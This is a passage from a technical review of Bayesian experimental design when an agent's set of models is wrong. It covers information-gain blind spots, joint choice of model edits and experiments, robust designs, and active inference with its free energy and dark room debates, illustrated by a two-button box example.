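In successful searches, the entropy of the agent's beliefs fell by an average of 0.87, compared with 0.39 for an agent that had trained on example searches and didn't use information gain. A fall in entropy shows that an agent has become more confident, but not that it is right. The probabilities the agent had given to the places it visited are better evidence of accuracy, averaging 0.45 for places that contained the object and 0.31 for those that did not.

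The method depends on how well the language model predicts what the agent might see. With smaller models, these predictions were often unreliable, and the ranking of places hardly changed as the search went on. Bae and colleagues treat the calculated gains mainly as a way to rank places, not as accurate amounts of information. A ranking is enough for choosing the next place to check, but an agent would need accurate amounts to decide whether a check is worth the time or effort, or when to stop.

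## Looking for evidence that the set itself is wrong

The methods in the previous section all choose observations by comparing the listed worlds with one another. But an observation that doesn't help tell the listed worlds apart can still be strong evidence against all of them. An agent that chooses observations only to find out which listed world is true may never make such an observation, so it may never discover that its set is wrong.

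### The blind spot

Suppose the agent with the box still considers only worlds 1 and 2. It presses A, because the expected information gain is 0.278 bits for A and zero for B, to which both worlds give a chance of one half. Once the odds on world 1 reach 64 to 1, the expected gain from A falls to 0.018 bits, but the gain from B is still zero, so the agent presses A again. It will never find the fault at B, although the fault is easy to find. Each press of B on the actual box gives an average of 0.53 bits of evidence against both worlds and in favour of a world with the right chance for B.

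The two worlds don't have to agree exactly about B for this to happen. If world 2 gave B a chance of 0.55, the first press of B would be worth about 0.002 bits, and the agent would still press A every time.

Ma and colleagues prove a general version with two experiments. In the agent's class of models, the first experiment gives a reading with an unknown mean θ, and the second gives a reading with a mean of zero. Both have normally distributed noise with variance σ². In reality, the first experiment behaves as the class allows, but the second has a mean of Δ, which is not zero. An agent that always chooses the experiment with the largest expected gain about θ will never run the second one:

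1. After *n* readings from the first experiment, the agent's uncertainty about θ has a variance *v_n*, which is always above zero.
2. The expected gain from one more reading is ½ log(1 + *v_n*/σ²), which is also above zero.
3. In the agent's class, the second experiment's reading has nothing to do with θ, so its expected gain is exactly zero. The agent therefore runs the first experiment again.
4. The first experiment's readings have the same distribution in reality as in the class, so they give the agent no sign that the class is wrong.

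If the starting variance equals σ², the first reading provides 0.5 bits of information and the hundredth about 0.007. Penalizing the agent for each reading would not help, because it would eventually stop without having run the second experiment. The evidence ratio, which compares the whole set with a flexible rival forecaster, would not help either, because it uses only results the agent has already collected.

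Looking several steps ahead solved the problem of resting B before a press, but it doesn't help here because, in both of the agent's worlds, B's results are unrelated to anything the agent is unsure about. Adding presses of B to a plan of any length therefore adds no expected information. Box and Hill's criterion, Chernoff's rule and a committee's disagreement also give B a score of zero. So when models agree closely, they may be right, or they may all omit the same thing.

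### The dawn ritual

An agent may also run a test because the result could improve its later decisions, and it can get stuck in the same way. Halpern and colleagues define a *steady state* as a combination of beliefs and an action that meets two conditions:

- The action is the best one according to the agent's beliefs, counting both its immediate payoff and the value of what the agent expects to learn from it.
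- The results of the action do not change those beliefs.

The tribe that performs a ritual to make the sun rise is in this state. Its model assigns a payoff of 9 to performing the ritual and 0 to skipping it. Both this model and the true one predict a sunrise after the ritual, so the sunrise gives the tribe no reason to revise its model, and it performs the ritual again the next day.

The tribe stays in this state for two reasons. It is certain of its model, so it expects to lose 9 units and learn nothing by skipping a morning. The false and true models also make the same prediction for the action it prefers. The governor who offered a bounty for cobras was just as certain, but the action he preferred happened to expose his mistake.

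A little doubt may be enough to make the test worthwhile. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 units, the ritual takes 1 unit of effort, and the tribe values each day 1% less than the day before. If being right about the ritual means the tribe loses one day of sunlight and can then resume, skipping one morning is worthwhile when the tribe gives at least an 8.3% probability to the sun rising anyway. If the tribe thinks the sun would never return, that probability has to be at least 90%.

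*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that an agent can consider a huge range of possibilities and still avoid the test that would correct its beliefs. Its example is AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some weight to every environment in a very large class. With a *dogmatic prior*, AIXI starts out giving a very high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. Following the policy never produces evidence against this environment, so AIXI keeps following it unless it expects the policy to do very badly, in which case it has little to lose by deviating.

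False beliefs can persist even when the agent considers the truth possible and has no such fear. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) studies a decision maker who is overconfident but gives some probability to the truth, updates by Bayes' rule and experiments optimally. Her overconfidence can still last forever. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) explains that her actions keep varying, but by less and less, so the total information they produce is finite. For example, if her successive actions produced 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 bits and so on, the total would never exceed 1.65 bits.

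A rule for switching to a better model does not guarantee that an agent escapes a wrong one either. In an example from *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an agent changes models when the data are sufficiently more probable under a rival. One extreme result makes it adopt a rival, but the next result sends it back to its old model. It then has a positive probability of repeating one action forever, because the results of that action fit the old model.

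### Choosing a change and an experiment together

If the agent suspects that B may be weak, it has a reason to press B, even if it has not yet added a world in which B is weak. Ma and colleagues build a discovery system on this idea. It proposes *edits*, which are specific changes to its current class of models, and looks for experiments whose results the current class could not explain if the edit were correct. The score for an edit *m* is

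$$J(m, w) = \min_{\theta} \sum_{e} w(e)\, \text{KL}\left(q_m(\cdot \mid e) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid e)\right)$$

Here *w*(*e*) is the share of experiment *e* in a planned set of experiments, *q_m* is what the edited model predicts from the data so far, and *p*_θ is what the current class predicts with its adjustable values set to θ. The minimum is reached at the single setting of θ whose predictions come closest to the edited model's across the whole set of experiments. A high score means that even this setting's predictions differ greatly from the edited model's.

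Suppose the edit is "B works 10% of the time and A is as in world 1". Pressing A scores zero, because world 1 makes the same prediction as the edit. Pressing B scores 0.53 bits, because both worlds' predictions are equally far from the edit's. Expected information gain would rank A above B.

A vague edit is less useful. If the edit is "B could have any chance between 0 and 1", its forecast for a single press is one half, the same as in worlds 1 and 2, so one press scores zero. A run of 12 presses, treated as one experiment, scores 2 bits, because this edit makes very high and very low totals much more likely than a fair coin does. Each experiment in Ma and colleagues' main tests produces 64 observations.

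A mixture of experiments can be more useful than any single experiment because one setting has to fit them all. Suppose two experiments have the same unknown mean in the current class, but their means differ by 2σ in the edited model. The class can match either experiment alone by adjusting its mean, so each scores zero. If a share *w* of the measurements comes from the first experiment, the score is 2*w*(1 − *w*) nats per measurement, which is highest for an even split, at 0.5. The first rejection threshold is 40, or 3.7 nats, so an even split should need seven or eight measurements if the edit is right. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the actual number was 12% to 28% above this kind of estimate.

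In the main tests, the system works as follows:

1. Propose 16 edits and consider 32 possible experiments for each.
2. Rank the pairs by score, complexity, the reliability of their forecasts and the cost of the experiment. A weight of 0.10 on coverage keeps the system from concentrating on a narrow range of experiments.
3. Run the chosen experiment and update the evidence ratio.
4. If the ratio passes the threshold, revise the class. If no available edit then has enough support, report that the list of edits is insufficient.

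The edits can add interactions between variables, effects that level off, outside forces, delays, a hidden variable or a change in how the instrument transforms what it measures. The system can combine up to three edits.

In one simulation, the true response levelled off but looked almost straight over the range of the starting data, so more measurements there would have helped little. The system chose an experiment 2.6 times beyond the edge of the range. The evidence ratio then passed the threshold, and the revised model predicted a separate test run well.

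### How well the joint choice worked

Ma and colleagues trained the system on 2,000 simulated environments with known mechanisms and tested it on 400 others. In each environment, the system started with data from eight experiments and a class of models that might not include the true mechanism. It could then run up to 32 more experiments.

| Method | Mechanisms identified exactly | Experiments used |
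|---|---|---|
| Experiments spread evenly over the range | 47.0% | 30.9 |
| Experiments on which the candidate models disagree | 57.8% | 28.7 |
| Revision when prediction errors are large | 62.0% | 25.1 |
| LLM-ACES, which uses a language model to propose formulas | 73.5% | 24.9 |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 76.3% | 23.8 |
| A larger fixed library of formulas | 77.0% | 26.8 |
| The same evidence test, with edits and experiments chosen separately | 79.5% | 21.6 |
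| Joint choice of edits and experiments | 89.5% | 18.7 |

The comparison with the separate method is the most informative, because both methods use the same evidence test. The joint method did better by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6.5 to 13.75. The difference was largest, at 14 points, when the missing mechanism changed how the instrument reported the system's behaviour, and smallest, at 7.5 points, for interactions between variables. With 64 experiments, the separate method identified 87.5%, which was still less than the joint method identified with 32.

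Listing more models in advance is a poor substitute for choosing good experiments. The method with the larger library fitted 422 candidate models per environment, compared with 46 for the joint method, but still identified fewer mechanisms.

Removing parts of the system shows that it depends on more than fitting all the experiments jointly. The success rate fell to 82.8% when the system used the score alone to choose pairs. It fell to 85.0% with poorly calibrated forecasts, which also raised the share of unnecessary revisions from 1.9% to 5.9%. Without training, it fell to 78.8%, slightly below the separate method's rate. Much of the advantage therefore comes from having learned which experiments tend to reveal which mechanisms, and an agent in an unfamiliar field might not have that knowledge. Some of the advantage remained when Ma and colleagues left one type of edit out of training but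 kept it available in the tests. The joint method then identified 79.2% of the mechanisms and the separate method 68.0%.

It also did better on equations from two public collections. On 63 systems from ODEBench, it found the right revision in 69.8% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the separate method. On 60 systems from ODEBase, the figures were 73.3% and 60.0%. In 55 trials in simulated physics worlds, it succeeded 42 times and the comparison method 34 times, but five of the eight extra successes came from a single world.

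Experiments cannot always single out one mechanism. When only one formula fitted every possible experiment, the system found it 91% of the time. When several formulas made the same predictions, the system found the exact one in at most 52% of cases, but in at least 94% it found either that formula or one that no available experiment could distinguish from it.

### Recognising that no available change is enough

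Ma and colleagues also tested 200 environments whose mechanisms no available edit could express, such as sudden switching between behaviours. The right response was to reject the current class and report that the list of edits was insufficient.

| Method | Reported an insufficient list | Supported a wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments spread evenly over the range | 42% | 31% |
| LLM-ACES | 51% | 26% |
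| Edits and experiments chosen separately | 70% | 14% |
| Joint choice | 88% | 5.5% |

The joint method found the blind spot much more often, even though it didn't know what was in it. An agent that knows its list is insufficient can ask for help or search more widely instead of settling for the best available edit. But the system can't invent the missing mechanism. Ma and colleagues also note that its experiments are repeatable simulations, and that costly or irreversible experiments would require more efficient methods.

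### A reserve of random tests

A much simpler precaution is to choose some tests at random, whatever the agent expects to learn from them. With two buttons, an agent that presses a random one 10% of the time and otherwise presses A will press B 5% of the time. It would need about 240 presses to press B 12 times, which was enough to reject worlds 1 and 2 in the earlier example. With 100 buttons and a fault in only one, it would need about 12,000 presses to press the faulty button 12 times. The agent can test at random without any theory of what its set of worlds is missing, but this is slow when there are many possible tests, and it is suitable only if every test is safe.

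Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman make a stronger case for random tests in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*. They simulate scientists who run experiments, form theories and share their results. Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) describes the version published in February 2026. In that version, simulated scientists who chose experiments at random developed theories that predicted better than those of scientists who tried to confirm theories, falsify them or settle disagreements. The scientists whose theories guided their experiments collected a narrower range of data, rated their theories highly and never found out that these were often wrong.

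This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' results, where spreading experiments evenly did worst, but the tasks were different. The simulated scientists had to describe a whole unknown world, so gaps in their data hurt their performance. Ma and colleagues' system had to find a particular missing mechanism and usually had the right edit on its list. Random testing is probably most valuable when the agent has little idea what it might be missing, and less valuable when it has a good list of candidates.

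Even random choice requires a list of things to vary. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) imagines a researcher who studies charts and randomly picks which designs to compare, what to ask viewers and what kind of data to show. The researcher must first decide that these are the things to vary. Likewise, an agent that chooses buttons at random but presses one every second will never discover that button B works better after a minute's rest.

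### Designs that tolerate a wrong set

Other methods aim to limit the damage if the set is wrong. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study the damage caused by active learning choosing examples unlike those the agent will later face. This sampling bias matters much more when the model is wrong.

In their first test, the true curve is *y* = 1 + 2*x* − 0.5*x*², but the agent fits a straight line. Suppose *x* can be anything from 0 to 4. Measurements at the two ends give the most information about a straight line, so the agent measures there. The curve has a height of 1 at both ends, so the agent fits a flat line at 1, although the curve reaches 3 in the middle. This line's average squared error over the range is 2.13. The best possible straight line is flat at 2.33 and has an error of 0.36. The agent's choice of measurements has made its error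 six times as large as the best line's, and more measurements at the ends will not reduce it.

Tang and colleagues' first remedy multiplies the expected information gain by a correction:

$$\text{score}(x) = \text{gain}(x) \times \left(1 - \lambda\, \frac{D_{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

*D* measures how far the agent's chosen inputs are from a sample of the inputs it will face, before and after adding *x*, and λ sets the strength of the correction. A second version also favours measurements that are likely to shift the model's predictions in the opposite direction to its built-in error. The agent must know what inputs to expect and choose the strength of each correction.

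In three tests with misspecified models, the second version predicted better than random choice, ordinary information gain and the first version. But in two of them its inputs were the least representative, so representativeness can't explain its success there. Whether the method helps also seems to depend on what is wrong with the model. When Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) tested it on a drug-concentration problem with outliers or the wrong noise distribution, in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, its error was much higher than the other methods' errors.

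Barlas and colleagues instead change how the agent learns from each result. Their update replaces the probability of an observation with a measure of how badly a world fits it:

$$\text{new weight} \propto \text{old weight} \times e^{-\omega\, \times\, \text{loss}}$$

The learning rate ω controls how strongly the data affect the agent's beliefs. Some versions of the loss give less influence to observations far from what the agent expected. The agent uses the same loss to choose experiments, so it doesn't seek results it would mostly ignore.

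This often helped when the data contained outliers. In a search for two signal sources with some corrupt readings, the new method located both sources, which the standard method failed to do. On the drug problem, however, it learned more slowly than the standard method when the model was correct. The agent also has to choose ω before it has any data, and a poor choice can make its predictions worse. With one type of loss and ω set to 0.2, predictions on the drug problem deteriorated as data accumulated when the model was misspecified.

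The main risk of dismissing an unexpected reading is that it may be evidence of a world the agent hasn't considered. If a camera sometimes malfunctions, it makes sense to give little weight to a strange image. But if the lamp lights when nobody is near the box, an agent that treats this as a camera fault will discard evidence it needs.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, prepare for the worst case. They imagine an opponent who can change the process that produces the data, within a fixed KL divergence of the agent's model, to make the experiments as uninformative as possible. The agent chooses the experiments that do best against this opponent, and updates by

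$$\text{new weight} \propto \text{old weight} \times P(o \mid w)^{\alpha}$$

with α between 0 and 1. The more freedom the opponent has, the lower α is. With α = 0.5, each light on A doubles the odds on world 1 instead of multiplying them by 4, so three more lights than failures give odds of 8 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. The expected gain from the first press of A falls from 0.278 to 0.152 bits.

In a simulated comparison of two product variants, the standard method assigned 41 of 100 people to the first variant, and its estimates had an average error of 0.106. With α = 0.147, the worst-case method assigned nobody to the first variant, and the error fell to 0.071. The agent therefore relied entirely on its starting beliefs about that variant. These were good enough in this simulation, but the experiment could not have shown if they were wrong.

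None of these three methods would make the agent with the box press B. Tang and colleagues multiply the information gain by a correction, but the gain from B is zero, so the product is zero too. The other two methods change how strongly a result affects the agent's beliefs, but worlds 1 and 2 fit every result from B equally well, so the expected gain is still zero.

### Designs that expose a wrong set

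Statisticians have long distinguished between designs that limit the harm from a wrong model and designs that help detect that the model is wrong, as in the title of *Model-robust and model-sensitive designs* (2005). *Sequential robust response surface strategy* describes an experimenter who fits a straight line but fears that the true response is curved. Some designs limit the error in the line's predictions if the response is curved, while others give a good chance of detecting the curve, and ideally the experimenter wants both.

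*Response surface designs for the detection of model inadequacy* (1975) concentrates on detecting terms missing from a model. The experimenter specifies which terms might be missing, and the chance of detecting them depends on their size, the noise and the choice of measurement points. For the curve from 0 to 4, the missing term is *x*². If a share *m* of the measurements is in the middle and the rest are split between the ends, the strength of the evidence for curvature is proportional to *m*(1 − *m*). It is zero when all the measurements are at the ends, because a straight line can always pass through two points, and greatest when half are in the middle.

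Straight-line predictions are best when two thirds of the measurements are in the middle, which gives a flat line at 2.33. This design detects curvature almost as well as the half-and-half one, so it can serve both purposes here. However, it estimates the slope less precisely, because measurements in the middle provide no information about the slope.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it costs | Can it expose a wrong set? |
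|---|---|---|---|
| Random or evenly spread tests | The fault lies within the range of available tests, and the tests are safe | Many tests that reveal nothing | Yes, but slowly if there are many places to look |
| Correcting for unrepresentative samples | The agent knows what inputs it will face | Some information about the current model | Only by chance |
| Giving less weight to unexpected data | Unexpected readings are mostly errors | Slower learning if the model is right | No, and it may hide the evidence |
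| Preparing for the worst case | The truth is within a chosen distance of the model | Caution that may be unnecessary | Only by chance |
| Testing for specified missing terms | The experimenter can say what may be missing | Less precise estimates of the current model | Yes, for those terms |
| Joint choice of edits and experiments | Suitable edits and training environments are available | Training and a search over many pairs | Yes, sometimes even when no edit is right |

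A design that exposes one fault can still miss another. Suppose the true curve also contains the term *x*(*x* − 2)(*x* − 4). This term is zero at 0, 2 and 4, so measuring only at those three points would never reveal it, even though it raises the curve by 3 at *x* = 1. An experimenter who suspected only *x*² would have no reason to measure there, but a few measurements at random points would probably reveal the term.

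## Active inference and its treatment of information

Most of the methods so far choose observations only for what they reveal. An agent usually has another goal as well, such as lighting a lamp, and active inference combines both aims in a single score for each action. Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed the theory to explain perception and action together. It builds on the *free energy principle*, which holds that living things survive by keeping their surprise low. For example, a person's body temperature stays within a narrow range, so a reading of 30°C would be very surprising.

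### Variational free energy

The agent starts with a *generative model*, a joint probability distribution over hidden states and the observations they cause. In an example from Da Costa and colleagues, the hidden state is the temperature of a heat source and the observation is a feeling of warmth. For the box, the hidden state is which world is actual, and the observation is whether the lamp lights.

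To calculate the surprise of an observation exactly, the agent has to add up its probability under every hidden state, which often takes too long. It can instead minimise the *variational free energy*:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[\ln q(s) - \ln P(o, s)\right] = -\ln P(o) + \text{KL}\left(q(s) \,\|\, P(s \mid o)\right)$$

Here *o* is the observation, *s* is the hidden state and *q*(*s*) is the agent's approximate belief about it. The first term on the right is the surprise. The second measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give, and it is never negative, so the free energy is never below the surprise.

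Suppose worlds 1 and 2 start out equally likely and A lights the lamp. The surprise is 1 bit. If the agent leaves its belief at one half each, the free energy is 1.32 bits. If it moves to 0.8 and 0.2, as Bayes' rule requires, the free energy falls to its minimum of 1 bit. Better beliefs close the gap between free energy and surprise, but they can't reduce the surprise of an observation already made. To lower its surprise, the agent has to act so that it observes something else.

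### Expected free energy

An agent that is choosing an action doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it needs a second quantity that averages over its predictions. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes the two as separate minimisations, one for perception and one for action. The agent's goals enter as probabilities. If it wants the lamp lit, its preference distribution, written *P̃*, gives a high probability to light. The *expected free energy* of an action *a* is

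$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o, s, \theta \mid a)}\left[\ln q(s, \theta \mid a) - \ln \tilde P(o, s, \theta)\right]$$

where θ stands for parameters, which are fixed features of the world such as a button's chance of working. Splitting this into information and preference takes three assumptions:

1. Preferences concern only observations. The agent can then write *P̃*(*o*, *s*, θ) as *P̃*(*o*) times its ordinary beliefs about *s* and θ after seeing *o*.
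2. The agent's approximate beliefs after the observation are close to the exact ones. Otherwise, an extra term appears that measures the error.
3. Before the observation, the agent's beliefs about the parameters don't depend on the hidden state or the action, so *q*(*s*, θ | *a*) = *q*(*s* | *a*) *q*(θ).

Substituting these gives

$$G(a) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\left[q(s \mid o, a) \,\|\, q(s \mid a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\left[q(\theta \mid s, o, a) \,\|\, q(\theta)\right] - \mathbb{E}\ln \tilde P(o)$$

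Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, call the three parts salience, novelty and instrumental value. Salience is the expected information gain about hidden states, and novelty is the expected information gain about parameters. Instrumental value, taken with its minus sign, is the average surprise of the outcome relative to the agent's preferences. To score a plan with several steps, the agent usually adds up the scores for each step. This requires a fourth assumption, that the agent can treat the steps separately.

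*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) gives another common form of *G*, as the sum of risk and ambiguity. *Risk* is the KL divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, and *ambiguity* is how unpredictable the observations would be if the agent knew the hidden causes. Minimising this sum is the same as minimising the earlier form of *G* under the assumptions above.

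The results also depend on what the modeller counts as hidden. If whether the lamp is on were a hidden state that the agent learns by looking, every press of B would give the agent 1 bit of information. The agent would then find B as informative as A, and would value a coin toss for the same reason. To avoid this, the hidden variable in the example below is the world, which stays the same from press to press.

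### The lamp with a preference for light

Suppose the agent's preference distribution gives light a probability of 0.8 and no light 0.2. If an action lights the lamp with probability *p*, its outcome has an expected surprisal of 2.32 − 2*p* bits under this distribution. Subtracting the action's expected information gain gives its expected free energy, and the agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy.

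| Situation | Action | Predicted chance of light | Preference cost | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| Start | B | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Odds of 64 to 1 on world 1 | A | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Odds of 64 to 1 on world 1 | B | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| After one failure on A | A | 0.32 | 1.68 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
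| After one failure on A | B | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |

At the start, the agent expects light equally often from both buttons and only A is informative, so it presses A. Once the agent considers world 1 much more probable, A is both more likely to produce light and more informative. The agent therefore leaves B untested, as did an agent that cared only about information.

The last two rows are worse for the agent. On the actual box, A fails on the first press 20% of the time. The agent then switches to B, which it expects to work half the time. No result from B changes its beliefs, so it keeps pressing B forever. It gets light on 10% of presses, whereas A would have given it light on 80%.

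This agent has all the evidence it needs to find out that its model is inadequate. Yet every press of B has a surprise of 1 bit, and the agent's variational free energy is also 1 bit, as low as its two worlds allow. The outcomes fit its preferences worse than it expected, at 2.12 bits per press instead of 1.32, but neither minimisation involves comparing those two numbers. Active inference reduces uncertainty about the unknowns in a model. The agent needs a separate test, such as the evidence ratio, to detect that the model is inadequate, and then a way to add worlds.

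Choosing actions with some randomness can help. Many active inference agents choose each action with a probability proportional to *e*^(−β*G*), with *G* in nats, instead of always taking the action with the lowest *G*. With β = 1, an agent with odds of 64 to 1 on world 1 would press B 40% of the time, but with β = 10 this falls to 1.5%. These presses only supply data, and the agent still has to test its worlds against that data.

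Changing the agent's model would help more. If the model allowed B's chance to be anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of fixing it at one half, the first press of B would be worth 0.279 bits, almost exactly as much as the first press of A. So the score can reward testing B, but only if the model already treats B's chance as uncertain.

### The dark room objection

A recurring objection to active inference is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The early paper *Reinforcement learning or active inference*, as quoted in *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, reports that friends and colleagues invariably responded, "I should just close my eyes or head for a dark room". Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020, and Seth (2020) was among those who replied. A review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle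 in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who calls the dark room a biological dead end and concludes that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that agents have prior beliefs, some of them inherited, about the states they normally occupy, and that most would find a dark room highly surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find it surprising. The agent that prefers light fits this account, since its preference penalty is 2.32 bits per step for sitting in the dark and 0.74 bits for pressing A once it is nearly sure of world 1.

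This answers the objection by changing what surprise means. After an hour in a dark room, a person can predict further darkness almost perfectly, so it is no longer surprising in the ordinary sense, only relative to the preference distribution. The preferences therefore explain why the person leaves, but a theorist could explain equally well why someone stays by giving them a preference for darkness. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* makes a similar complaint about a version of the reply in which agents leave because they are optimistic about what is outside. An agent that seeks out dark rooms would also be acting on what it expects, but we would not normally call that optimism.

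A second reply relies on information gain. An agent can learn nothing more from a familiar dark room, so if it minimises expected free energy, it has a reason to leave. But anyone who gives this reply concedes that minimising surprise is not the whole objective, and the reason to leave may not last. Suppose an agent slightly prefers the dark, giving it a probability of 0.55. Staying in the room has an expected free energy of 0.86 bits and pressing A for the first time has 0.73, so the agent leaves and presses A. If the lamp lights, pressing A again would have 0.88, so the agent returns to the room.

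### Does the information term follow from the free energy principle?

The second reply can defend the free energy principle itself only if the information term follows from the principle. Friston and others argue that it does, because an agent that minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so, and must therefore expect to choose actions with low free energy in the future. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) gives a more formal version, in which expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a future state. Da Costa and colleagues base their version on systems that persist in a steady state and have a boundary separating them from their surroundings. They report that the most likely actions of such systems minimise expected free energy.

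Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that the free energy of the future need not be expected free energy. They keep the form of variational free energy and average it over predicted observations:

$$\text{FEF}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o, s \mid a)}\left[\ln q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde P(o, s)\right]$$

Expected free energy uses *q*(*s* | *a*), the belief before the observation, where this formula uses *q*(*s* | *o*), the belief after it. The two formulas differ by exactly the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy includes this gain only because it is defined that way, and that their own extension discourages exploration.

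It either discourages the agent from seeking information for its own sake or merely gives it no reason to, depending on how the modeller writes the preferences. If the preferences enter as in the derivation above and the agent's inference is exact, only the preference term remains, so A and B tie at 1.32 bits at the start. If the agent instead treats its preferred chance of light as the chance in every world, information gain counts against an option. A then scores 1.60 bits and B 1.32, and the agent avoids A because it would learn something.

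Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. It includes information gain and reduces to variational free energy once the observation is known, but it also rewards unpredictable observations, even when the unpredictability is only noise. At the start, button A gets 0.28 bits for information and 0.72 for noise, while button B gets 1 bit for noise. The two buttons tie again, so this agent has no reason to prefer the informative one.

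Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show how an agent can seek information by minimising ordinary variational free energy. They multiply the generative model by *epistemic priors*, extra factors that make some actions and observations more probable. One of these favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about parameters. Minimising variational free energy then minimises expected free energy plus a complexity term, which penalises changes in belief.

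They tested the priors in three simulated environments. In the T-maze, the reward is in the left or right arm, and a cue elsewhere reveals which. The Reactivity Maze also has a cue, but moves can fail by chance and the agent can settle for a smaller, safe reward. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only its immediate surroundings. The comparison includes *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), a method in which the agent works out how its beliefs would change after each possible observation.

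| Method | T-maze: visited the cue | T-maze: found the reward | Reactivity Maze: succeeded | DoorKey: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Free energy with preferences only | 0% | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| The same, corrected for chance events | 0% | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 100% | 61% | Could not run |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 100% | 94% | Could not run |

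Without the priors, the agent never visited the cue in either maze. In DoorKey, the priors made no difference to the success rate, because the agent saw the key and door as it moved around and didn't need to go somewhere just to learn. Standard expected free energy did badly in the Reactivity Maze because it scores fixed sequences of actions. A fixed sequence can't include "go wherever the cue indicates", so the method undervalued the cue, and the agent visited it in only 66% of runs.

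Nuijten and colleagues see their result as reconciling planning with the free energy principle. It shows that one kind of calculation can cover both perception and planning. But they acknowledge constructing the priors to produce expected free energy, and the priors depend on beliefs the agent is still working out. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) adds more such priors to extend the method to more kinds of parameter. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) also obtains planning by "placing priors over paths". The principle therefore allows for information-seeking, but these derivations need an added assumption to produce it.

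An agent can also seek information without a special term for it in its objective. In the T-maze, a planner that scored plans only by expected reward, but accounted for what it would know after seeing the cue, would visit the cue because doing so raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%.

### Adaptive experiments with people

In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) use expected free energy to choose each participant's next question. They ran two live experiments with 200 people recruited online, using trivia questions.

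The first experiment measured how much each person knew. The model gave each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depended on the difference between them:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

The program started without the questions' difficulties and estimated them as it ran. It selected the question with the highest expected information gain and stopped when no question had an expected gain of at least 0.04 nats. Participants answered an average of 9.9 of the 15 questions. Early participants were given more questions because the program was still estimating the difficulties.

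Gautheron and colleagues simulated the shorter test on earlier data from people who had answered every question. With 9.6 questions per person, it kept 96% of the information about ability that the full set provided, more than the same number of randomly chosen questions kept. This is good evidence for choosing questions adaptively, but not for active inference in particular. No answer was preferable to any other in this experiment, so the method was identical to ordinary Bayesian experimental design.

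The second experiment did use preferences. Its aim was to find which of 15 questions about American history best distinguished people with a college education from people without one, while asking each person only five. The program added a bonus, scaled by a number γ, for questions that college-educated people tended to get right and others tended to get wrong. When γ is close to zero, the program chooses questions only for the information they provide, and when γ is large, it soon settles on whichever question looks best.

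Gautheron and colleagues estimate that, in a simple problem where each option has its own unknown chance of success, the program stops trying an option after about 1/(2γ*d*) observations, where *d* is how far the option falls short of the best one. An option that is 0.2 worse gets roughly 25 tries if γ is 0.1 and about eight if γ is 0.3.

In simulations based on answers from 200 more people, the method identified the best question up to about three times as often as dividing the questions evenly did. It was competitive with two specialised methods and sometimes beat them, depending on γ. In further simulations, it did better than both specialised methods when participants belonged to two groups, because it took account of how much an answer from each group would reveal. Without groups, and with many options, it was slower than a specialised method to find an option good enough to adopt after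 the experiment.

Gautheron and colleagues also checked the models halfway through each live experiment. They sorted the program's predictions into eight ranges of probability and compared the average prediction in each range with the share of answers that were correct. If the program predicts a 20% chance of a correct answer, about 20% of those answers should be correct. The predictions matched the answers well overall. In the first experiment they were slightly too cautious, which suggests that some questions separate strong and weak participants more sharply than the model assumed. In the second they were slightly less accurate, perhaps because the model treated the two education groups as unrelated.

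A check like this would expose the fault at button B if the agent pressed it, since the light would come on only once in 12 presses, although the agent predicted a 50% chance each time. But, like the evidence ratio, the check covers only the tests the agent chooses, so it would miss the fault if the agent always pressed A. Grouping predictions can also hide errors. If the agent predicted a 50% chance for each of two buttons whose actual chances were 10% and 90%, its predictions would look calibrated when grouped.

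### What active inference adds to experimental design

Much of active inference has an older equivalent.

| Term in active inference | Equivalent elsewhere |
|---|---|
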